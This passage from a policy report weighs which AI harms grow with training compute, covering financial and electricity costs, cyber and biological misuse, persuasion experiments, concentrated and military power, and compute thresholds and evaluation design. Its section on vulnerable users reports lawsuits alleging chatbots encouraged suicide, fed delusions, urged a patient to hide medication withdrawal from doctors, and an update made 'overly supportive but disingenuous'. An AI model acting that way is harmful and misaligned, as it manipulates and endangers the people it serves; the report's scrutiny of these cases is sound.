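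A slump would also hurt people who own no AI shares. The IMF calls AI investment "a key engine of growth" that has helped offset the economic damage from war in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). Governments have less room than usual to soften a downturn, because their debts are high and inflation has returned.

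On 26 November, the Bank of England similarly warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' total exposure exceeds $4 trillion, and that companies have raised billions through deals that keep the debt off their balance sheets. Such deals can prevent lenders from seeing all of a borrower's commitments and therefore from pricing the risk properly.

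The best evidence against these warnings is the growth in AI companies' revenue. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at almost $70 billion in September, compared with a little over $20 billion for 2025. If those figures are right, OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in less than a year.

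Whether that is enough depends on how long the equipment lasts. If the $725 billion bought equipment with a useful life of five years, the equipment would lose $145 billion in value each year, compared with the two developers' combined annual revenue of about $135 billion. The comparison is very rough, because the four companies also use their data centres for advertising and other customers. But the developers also have to pay for staff and electricity from that revenue, and another year of capital spending follows. The investment can pay off if revenue keeps growing quickly for several more years, but probably not if growth stops now.

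Technical progress could itself cause investment losses. The IMF sees "growing evidence" that AI may not need as much investment as companies have planned. Most of Anthropic's recent models used less training compute than Grok 4, which is consistent with this. Cheaper methods would benefit AI users but hurt anyone who had lent money against a data centre that was no longer needed.

Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Major share indices fell by around 4–6% over three months, but the Bank of England found that effects on other markets had so far been limited. This accidental test of the markets is mildly reassuring, but shareholders took those losses. Financial crises usually become severe when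 borrowers can't repay their debts, which hasn't happened yet.

### Who pays for the grid

Compute is linked more directly to electricity than to jobs or investment, since chips need power whenever they run. The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, by the International Energy Agency's estimate, and about 485 TWh in 2025. The increase is about what eight large nuclear reactors would generate running constantly for a year. These totals cover all data centres, including those that store email and stream films, so AI accounts for only part of them.

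A single training run uses little of this electricity. Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours. An H100 chip draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, and if we double that to allow for cooling and other equipment, the run would have used about 0.34 TWh, less than a thousandth of what data centres used in 2025. The electricity problem comes from running very large numbers of chips all year for training, experiments and customers, so a law that applied only to unusually large training runs would barely affect it.

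Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. But a large one can use as much as a city, and the local utility may have to build power lines and substations for it. Utilities usually recover such costs from all their customers. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why a data centre can either raise or lower other customers' bills. The utility divides its fixed costs evenly over every kilowatt-hour it sells, and the data centre buys 2 TWh a year.

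| Situation | Fixed costs per year | Electricity sold per year | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| It needs $100 million a year of new equipment | $1.1 billion | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents |
| It needs $400 million a year of new equipment | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |
| It needs $400 million a year, then closes | $1.4 billion | 10 TWh | 14.0 cents |

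Technology companies are therefore right that a data centre can make electricity cheaper for everyone if the grid has room for it, and opponents are right that it can raise bills if the grid is already full. The last row shows how electricity bills are linked to the borrowing. If AI revenue disappoints and a data centre closes, households could spend decades paying for the power lines that served it. Heavy demand can also raise the market price of electricity before anyone builds new infrastructure.

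Local opposition to data centres has become a serious political force in the United States. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The ballot measures are clearer evidence of what people object to, because the poll doesn't separate worry about electricity bills from worry about AI itself.

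Data centres are also one of the few parts of scaling on which the people affected have voted directly, which is what critics who stress consent ask for. But a local vote only protects the place that holds it. If a company builds in the next county and both counties share a grid, the people who voted against the data centre may still help pay for it.

### Instruments for each harm

Tests for dangerous abilities wouldn't directly reduce any of these harms. A model that refuses to help with biological weapons and never exceeds its authority can still do a junior lawyer's work. It needs just as much borrowed money and electricity as a dangerous one. Companies might even replace more workers with it, because they could leave it unsupervised for longer.

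Slowing down would give workers and schools more time and let grid construction catch up, but a sudden legal halt could cause the investor losses that the IMF fears, since companies have borrowed against revenue from models they haven't built yet. Slowing down also wouldn't stop companies from using existing models to replace entry-level workers. Each harm therefore needs its own remedy, and some of those remedies already exist.

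| Harm | Who has a duty now | Rules in force | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer first jobs | No body with a specific duty | Unemployment insurance, general training programmes | National Workforce Transition Fund, Economy of the Future Commission |
| Spreading financial losses | Central banks and financial supervisors | Bank capital rules and stress tests | Extra capital and limits on lending to AI companies |
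| Higher electricity bills | State utility commissions and the federal energy regulator | Approval of electricity prices, local restrictions | Federal protection for ratepayers |

Regulators are better placed to manage the risk to electricity customers than the risks to jobs and investment. State commissions already have to approve what many utilities charge, so they have the duty and much of the means to protect customers. In 2025, Ohio's commission required new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Such a rule can protect other customers from paying for a data centre that has closed, as in the last row of the example, but only if the company behind it can still pay.

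Congress may add federal rules. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would direct the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to protect ratepayers from data centres' energy and transmission costs. A separate House proposal, the No Harm Data Centers Act, would make data centres pay the full cost of the power and infrastructure they need. Senator Mark Warner wants data centres to disclose their energy use, water use and emissions, and to meet efficiency standards before they receive tax benefits.

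Financial supervisors also have a clear duty, but they lack the means to fulfil it completely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) sets out what its Financial Policy Committee is doing to remove or reduce risks to the British financial system. The committee can restrain British banks, but the biggest borrowers are American, and some of the money comes from pension funds and private lenders. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend that supervisors limit bank lending to AI companies and make banks hold extra capital against those loans. On the day it warned about AI, the Bank of England set out plans to reduce British lenders' overall capital requirements. It could still add a special requirement for AI loans, but a general cut leaves banks with less capital to absorb losses if those loans fail.

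The IMF's latest stress test gives a rough idea of the size of that cushion. In a severe downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their required capital, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers a general crisis, and most banks would get through it.

Existing policies are least suited to the risks to jobs. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually receives nothing. Yet the payroll data show companies hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing staff. Unemployment insurance would help if AI later caused large-scale layoffs.

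Warner's proposed National Workforce Transition Fund would use revenue linked to the depreciation of AI data centres to pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their workers. He and Senator Mike Rounds have also proposed a commission to identify how Congress should support workers as AI changes the job market. Retraining and tuition could help some graduates, but the grants reward companies for keeping people they already employ. A subsidy for hiring people into their first job would address the measured gap more directly. It would also help whichever explanation is right, because companies that avoid beginners because they are hard to train remotely could use the money to train them.

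## Social risks: misuse, persuasion, vulnerable users and concentrated power

The economic harms come mostly from people using AI as its developers intended. AI can also do harm when a criminal, a political campaign or an army uses it against others, or when a chatbot makes someone's crisis worse. Such harms support the critics' claim about scaling only if more compute increases them. If developers had stopped adding compute two years ago, some of these dangers would be much smaller today, but others would be about the same because they come from how a company designs its product and whom it allows to use it.

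### Attacks on computers

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model with a "High" level of cyber risk. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated "Critical", the higher of the two main levels in its framework. By OpenAI's judgement, the cyber risk of its models rose one level in less than seven months. The February rating was a precaution, so GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached High, in which case the rise was steeper.

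According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working programs to exploit them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

The low price matters because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each $50 run has a 2% chance of breaking into a system. If the runs are independent, 100 of them cost $5,000 and give an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). An older model with a 0.01% chance per run would give about a 1% chance for the same money. The attacker therefore benefits both from the compute a developer uses to train a better model and from the compute used to run it many times.

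Defenders can search their own software with the same models and fix the flaws they find. These figures also measure what models can do, not how many crimes people have committed with them. But if developers had stopped scaling two years ago, attackers would have far less capable tools, so this harm fits the critics' claim well.

### Biological weapons

A randomised trial in biology gave a more reassuring result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies'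 safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, so that ten of the 77 had finished, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Other measures slightly favoured AI. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That makes a very large effect unlikely but is compatible with a modest effect or none.

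The chat records help explain why AI didn't help more. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for another task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from video than to learn from text.

The trial's main limit is that it ran from June to August 2025, and there seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares it with a newer study of tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The two studies used different tasks as well as different models, and answering questions about a virus is much easier than making one, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models would help novices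 more in a laboratory.

The same review weakens an argument against new standards. Ball would rely partly on companies that make DNA to order to check their customers. According to the review, AI agents did better than the median human expert on several computer-based tasks, including evading such checks. The companies can improve their screening, but they would have to keep doing so as the models improve.

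More compute therefore probably increases the biological risk too, though less directly than it increases the risk of computer attacks, because even a better model can't do physical laboratory work. That limit will matter less if automated laboratories become common.

### Persuasion

With persuasion, a larger model helps surprisingly little. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation. On average, a model with ten times the compute changed people's opinions by another 1.59 points. As a formula:

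extra persuasion ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(k)

Here k is the factor by which compute grows. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need about 160 times as much (10^(3.5/1.59)), which would take just over three years if compute grew fivefold a year. Even 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute may be too high for commercial models, because among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

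Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Personal information about the participant added less than half a point, which should ease fears that AI will exploit each voter's psychological weaknesses.

Later training could make up for a model's small size. The researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, then had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the most promising one. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. A law that covered only the largest training runs would not apply to a small model like this.

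AI is probably more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text conversations. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint that has since been revised, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offered cash prizes to elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying its replies remained 4.1 points behind.

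The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, raised it by 6.6 pence. AI thus increased donations by more than three times as much, although the canvassers had to work in writing, which may not be what they do best.

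AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions changed better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. This fits the earlier experiments, in which the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

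When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore have to reach voters shortly before they vote, or keep reaching them. It would also have to get them to chat, and unpaid voters may not be willing to talk for as long as the paid participants in the first study, who spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation.

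If developers had stopped adding compute two years ago, persuasive AI would probably be slightly weaker but nearly as worrying. How a model is trained and instructed affects the harm more than the amount of compute does.

### Chatbots and vulnerable users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets people talk to fictional characters. Her teenage son had died by suicide after forming a deep relationship with its chatbots. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the company, its founders and Google settled her case and four others in January 2026. The terms were not immediately available.

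The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the first such suit against OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people he loved and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement before safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was to blame. The family's lawyer says the company argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

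Later suits allege other kinds of harm. One alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who killed his mother and then himself. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes another, which alleges that GPT-4o planned a woman's withdrawal from medicine she needed and urged her not to tell her doctors. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

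Courts had decided very little about responsibility by the spring of 2026. In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway said at an early stage that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as the American think tank AEI quotes her. The US Constitution protects speech, and such protection would defeat most claims of this kind. The AEI article argues that courts should grant it. In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve suits against OpenAI to handle them together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a procedural ruling in April, in which a federal judge let the killer's family continue their own suit alongside one that his mother's estate had brought. None of these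 decisions established that a chatbot caused a death.

OpenAI also argues that the law on defective products doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it can't be considered a product. It made this argument to a Florida court in October, in a case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts accept the argument, families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence, and companies would have less reason to fix a dangerous design before it hurts someone.

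Causation will be hard to prove whatever the courts say about products. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 27,000 people in a group of 300 million would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have discussed suicide with a chatbot. The number of lawsuits therefore can't show how much harm chatbots do or whether they also save lives, although the records of a conversation may be very strong evidence in a particular case.

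Companies have made changes under this pressure. Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. After the Raine suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. In February 2026, it removed GPT-4o, which critics had found too agreeable, from its consumer app. Complaints have continued. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, say that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life in March 2026 and that nobody warned them before he died in April, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If their account is right, they did not receive the kind of alert that OpenAI had announced months earlier.

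The best evidence that these harms come from design is how quickly a company can change a model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after releasing it because the update had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous", in the company's words (Lawdragon, 2026). OpenAI didn't need a smaller model to do this. The epilepsy suit alleges a similar problem with OpenAI's priorities, in that its published rules for its models treat copyright as a limit that users can't override but give less weight to guidance on medical advice.

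Scaling may still contribute indirectly. The Raine family's lawyer says OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to try to win the AI race. Companies that spend billions on compute also need many users who come back often, and an agreeable chatbot is one way to get them. But a company could fix most of these problems while continuing to scale, and stopping would not necessarily fix any of them.

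### Who can afford a frontier model

Compute has a much more direct effect on who holds power over AI, because almost no university, charity or small country can afford to compete with the leading developers. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the estimated 246 million chip-hours that went into Grok 4 would cost about $490 million. If the cost of a leading run grows 3.5-fold a year, the equivalent run two years later would cost about $6 billion. Better methods can make a particular model much cheaper, but the experiments needed to develop them also cost money.

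The companies that can pay could gain influence as well as revenue. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Rich campaigns and governments might buy better systems than their opponents. Even if everyone had equal access, the developer could decide which positions its model will produce arguments for. Suppose both sides in a referendum use the same company's model, and it produces slightly better arguments for one of them. Neither side could easily detect this, and the company might not have intended it.

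Open-weight models are the best evidence against a lasting monopoly. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by only about three months on average. A gap remained in September 2026. Xiaomi says its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index that month, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, though it isn't clear how many months that difference represents. But if people can download a model almost as good as the best closed one a few months after its release, no company can withhold those abilities for long or charge whatever it likes for them.

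Freely downloadable models help users more than would-be developers. Most people who download a model couldn't have trained it, and the company that released it can choose not to release the next one. A lead of a few months could also be decisive if AI speeds up AI research as much as METR's findings suggest.

A short lag also makes misuse harder to manage. Suppose a closed model finds 1,000 serious vulnerabilities, and programmers can fix 20 a week. If attackers can download an equally capable model after three months, 740 of the vulnerabilities will still be unfixed. With a lag of a year, programmers would have time to fix them all. But a longer lag also leaves power concentrated for longer. Many critics of the AI companies worry about both risks, but they rarely say which one they would accept more of to reduce the other.

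### Military use

Military use of AI makes concentrated power more dangerous because those who hold it gain force as well as influence. Governments have always needed many people to carry out attacks or watch their own citizens, and some of those people might refuse. AI can do part of that work, and it won't refuse unless its developer has trained it to do so.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military applications, but the Future of Life Institute says they gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of its model, the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This suggests that a company can keep such a promise even when it loses business by doing so. But a government can look for another supplier, and the institute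 lists xAI and Mistral among the companies actively seeking defence work.

Even a company that limits how its model is used may not know whether a military customer respects those limits. During the US campaign against Iran, a strike reportedly killed around 120 children. When reporters asked about Anthropic's possible role, Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the company's system. He also said the use didn't violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. This account comes from the institute, which is a critic of the companies and relies here on press reports, and what AI contributed to the strike remains unclear.

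A human decision is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. If a system proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer reviews them all, the officer has a minute for each. The agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in major military operations has the same weakness, because a person who approves every proposal would still count as involved.

More compute can make AI more useful to an army, but a government could misuse existing models. Commanders and lawmakers decide how much a human checks the AI and whom the government may watch.

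### Which harms grow with compute

| Harm | Does more compute increase it? | What else matters most | Who is responsible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computers | Yes, clearly | Access to models, speed of repairs | Police and cyber agencies, mainly for the attacks |
| Biological weapons | Probably, but trials are out of date | Laboratory skill, access to DNA | Laboratory and health authorities |
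| Political persuasion | A little | Later training, instructions, number of conversations | Election authorities, mainly for campaigns |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Mostly indirectly | Chatbot design, age limits, alerts | Courts and attorneys general, mainly after the harm |
| Concentrated power | Yes, for building models | Open-weight releases | Competition authorities, for markets but not political influence |
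| Military misuse | Partly | Government decisions, quality of human checks | Defence ministries and legislatures |

The critics' claim is strongest for cyberattacks and the concentration of power, and responsibility for managing both risks is only partly assigned. Police can pursue an attacker, but that power doesn't give them the duty or the means to measure what the next model will be able to do.

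The US government has begun to intervene before attacks happen. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and later lifted the restrictions. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly says that Anthropic has agreed to look for security risks in its models and tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic is able to do this, and the agreement gives it something like a duty to. But the agreement doesn't bind any other company, and it leaves one department and one developer to decide between themselves who may use a powerful model, which also concentrates power.

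## What evaluations and safety standards would have to show

A safety standard must first define which models it covers. This involves a trade-off, because the measures available earliest are poor indicators of risk, and the best indicators become available only later. Developers of covered models must then provide evidence that their models are safe enough. Testing alone can't provide that evidence for rare but serious failures.

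### Choosing a threshold

A regulator could decide which models to cover based on training compute, what a model can do, the developer's revenue or the effect a model has already had. Bommasani and colleagues compare such thresholds by when the value becomes known, how easy it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it.

| Threshold | When the value becomes known | Ease of measurement | Can outsiders check it? | Where it misses the risk |
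|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly easy | Yes, with access to data-centre records | Ignores better methods and how people use the model |
| Dangerous abilities | During or after training | Hard, with few agreed tests | Yes, by repeating the tests | Misses abilities that nobody tests for |
| Developer's revenue | Before training | Easy | Yes, from company accounts | Misses small developers of powerful models |
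| Observed impact | After release | Hard for open models | Partly | Comes too late to prevent the first harm |

Compute is the only one of these measures that gives any information about a particular model before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments otherwise often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A high compute threshold also exempts most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford such training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that a limit on compute also restrains dangers that no one has thought to test for.

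A revenue threshold protects start-ups from the cost of compliance, but it is a poor indicator of danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because a small developer such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential model. A supermarket chain with enormous revenue, by contrast, may only be trying out a chatbot.

The European Union already uses an impact threshold for online platforms, which face extra scrutiny once they have 45 million monthly users there. This kind of threshold suits harms that build up with use, such as those from an overly agreeable chatbot, but not biological weapons, where one user could be enough to cause the harm.

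A threshold based on a model's capabilities fits the risk best, and Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to seeking mandatory national rules of this kind. But a model must be trained before it can be tested, and the developer often runs the tests. Citing an earlier New York policy on AI, Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't.

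Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. A law could use compute to choose which models need testing, then base the safeguards on the results.

### A model between two lines

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, the training compute is:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

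This much compute is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and far below California's threshold of 10²⁶. The model would therefore fall under the EU's rules for the most powerful models but not under California's, although it is equally dangerous in both places. The developer would need about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters.

The developer could also get below the EU's threshold without making the model weaker. If better methods triple training efficiency each year, as in Anthropic's example, an equally capable model needs only 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later. By then the threshold covers only models that would have needed more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the earlier methods.

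A model can also gain ability without crossing a training threshold by running for longer. The example model uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an agent that writes 100 million tokens during an attack uses 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about three millionths of the training compute. A training threshold doesn't count this use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a simulated corporate network in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

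A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Suppose the example model generates 5 trillion tokens and the developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, far below both thresholds, even though it may have much of the larger model's ability.

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, proposes counting all the computation that contributed to a model. The small model's total would include 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training the large one and 2 × 10²⁴ for writing the text, for a total of about 1.5 × 10²⁵. This solves the problem when one company owns both models. It works less well when a company has copied a rival's model through the rival's public service, because the company has no record of the rival's compute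 and a strong incentive not to report it.

Some dangerous models may need very little compute. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. A specialised system for designing proteins could fall far below any compute threshold set for language models, so it would need its own.

### Hard caps on compute

Most compute thresholds determine who has to do more paperwork and testing. Aguirre would instead ban anyone from exceeding certain limits, for example 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. The training cap is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. The running cap equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100 chips, which would take almost four months at that speed to reach the training cap.

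Under his plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, developers would have to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would include the example model. Chips in clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep running. An international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy would later take over, and could lower the caps as methods improve or raise them if someone proves larger systems are safe.

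*Keep the Future Human* defends hard limits on compute because they are unambiguous and because compute is much easier to control than the abilities of complex software. A developer can't get around a compute cap by choosing a convenient test. Al Ramiah and colleagues would enforce similar limits inside the chips themselves, although they concede that some of the hardware isn't ready. They would adjust the cap whenever a new model matched the best previous test scores with less compute.

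Models below the cap may still be dangerous. The cap would not have stopped most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less than a tenth of the compute it allows.

The cap would also have to fall quickly. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, then in six years a developer could use 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to achieve what takes 10²⁷ today. At Grok 4's rate of computation and the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $1.4 million. Thousands of organisations could afford it, and inspectors would struggle to find it. A hard cap therefore probably couldn't hold forever, but it could provide a delay of several years, which may be very valuable if people use the time to learn how to control more capable systems.

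### From a threat to a decision

A useful evaluation starts with a specific threat, such as a criminal group with little technical skill using the model to take over a mid-sized hospital's network within a week. "The model might be dangerous at hacking" is too vague to test. Specifying the attacker, the target and the time allowed lets people agree beforehand on what result would count as dangerous.

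The statement should also include alternative routes. The chance that a multi-step attack succeeds is the product of the chances of its steps, but Anterola and colleagues point out that some steps have substitutes, since an attacker can get in either by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each has an independent 20% chance of working, an attacker who tries both gets in 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). An evaluation that tried only one route would underestimate the chance of getting in by almost half.

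Testers then have to draw out the model's full ability by giving it good tools, letting it run for a long time and trying different instructions. Otherwise, the result only shows what an unskilled user would get from it. As with forecasts, they also have to fix the number of tokens and the surrounding software in advance.

The result of an evaluation also depends on what it counts. On a simulated 32-step network attack, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both completed 22 steps on average, according to Anterola and colleagues. But GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. The two models would have looked equal if only the average number of steps had been counted.

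Evaluators would next compare the model with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what a skilled jailbreaker or someone who stole the model could do, while testing with them shows what an ordinary customer could do. For an open-weight model, only the test without safeguards is relevant, since anyone can remove them. For a closed model, Anterola and colleagues want auditors to measure how often false identities pass the customer checks, how often monitoring misses misuse, and how well the company protects the model from theft.

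A result also needs a baseline of people who do the same task without the model, and the choice of baseline can affect whether a model looks acceptable. In biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. If a company instead compared each model with its predecessor, five generations could each multiply a novice's chance of success by 1.4 and each might look acceptable, even though together they would multiply it by more than five.

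Outsiders should then repeat the test. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a company may report that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests but withhold the requests and the scoring instructions.

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret, especially in biology. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that approved reviewers examine such tests confidentially. If even that is too dangerous, the company may still publish its claim, but that claim alone shouldn't justify a release. They propose this for scientific conference papers, but a regulator could adopt the same rule.

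Finally, the result has to lead to a decision the developer committed to in advance. In April 2026 OpenAI responded to GPT-5.5's results by classifying the model as High and adding safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require a response. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum under which both results would have triggered stronger safeguards.

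The decision has to come before internal use as well as before release. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR counted nine of twelve company policies that state conditions for halting deployment and eight that do so for halting development. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model revealed failures that earlier evaluations had missed.

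OpenAI has since begun requiring a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI set them itself. The processes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, cover internal use in only some cases.

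### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a developer wants to show that its agent attacks other systems without permission in fewer than one task in 10,000. It runs n tasks and sees no attacks. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

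The 3 in the 3/n bound appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials. If it sees a single attack, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and it needs about 47,000 trials in total with no second attack.

Running 30,000 trials is expensive when the tasks are long. If each trial took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's simulated network did, the full set would cost about $5 million and take 19 days with 1,000 trials running at once. A leading developer can afford this for one threat, but would struggle to repeat it for dozens of threats every time it updates a model.

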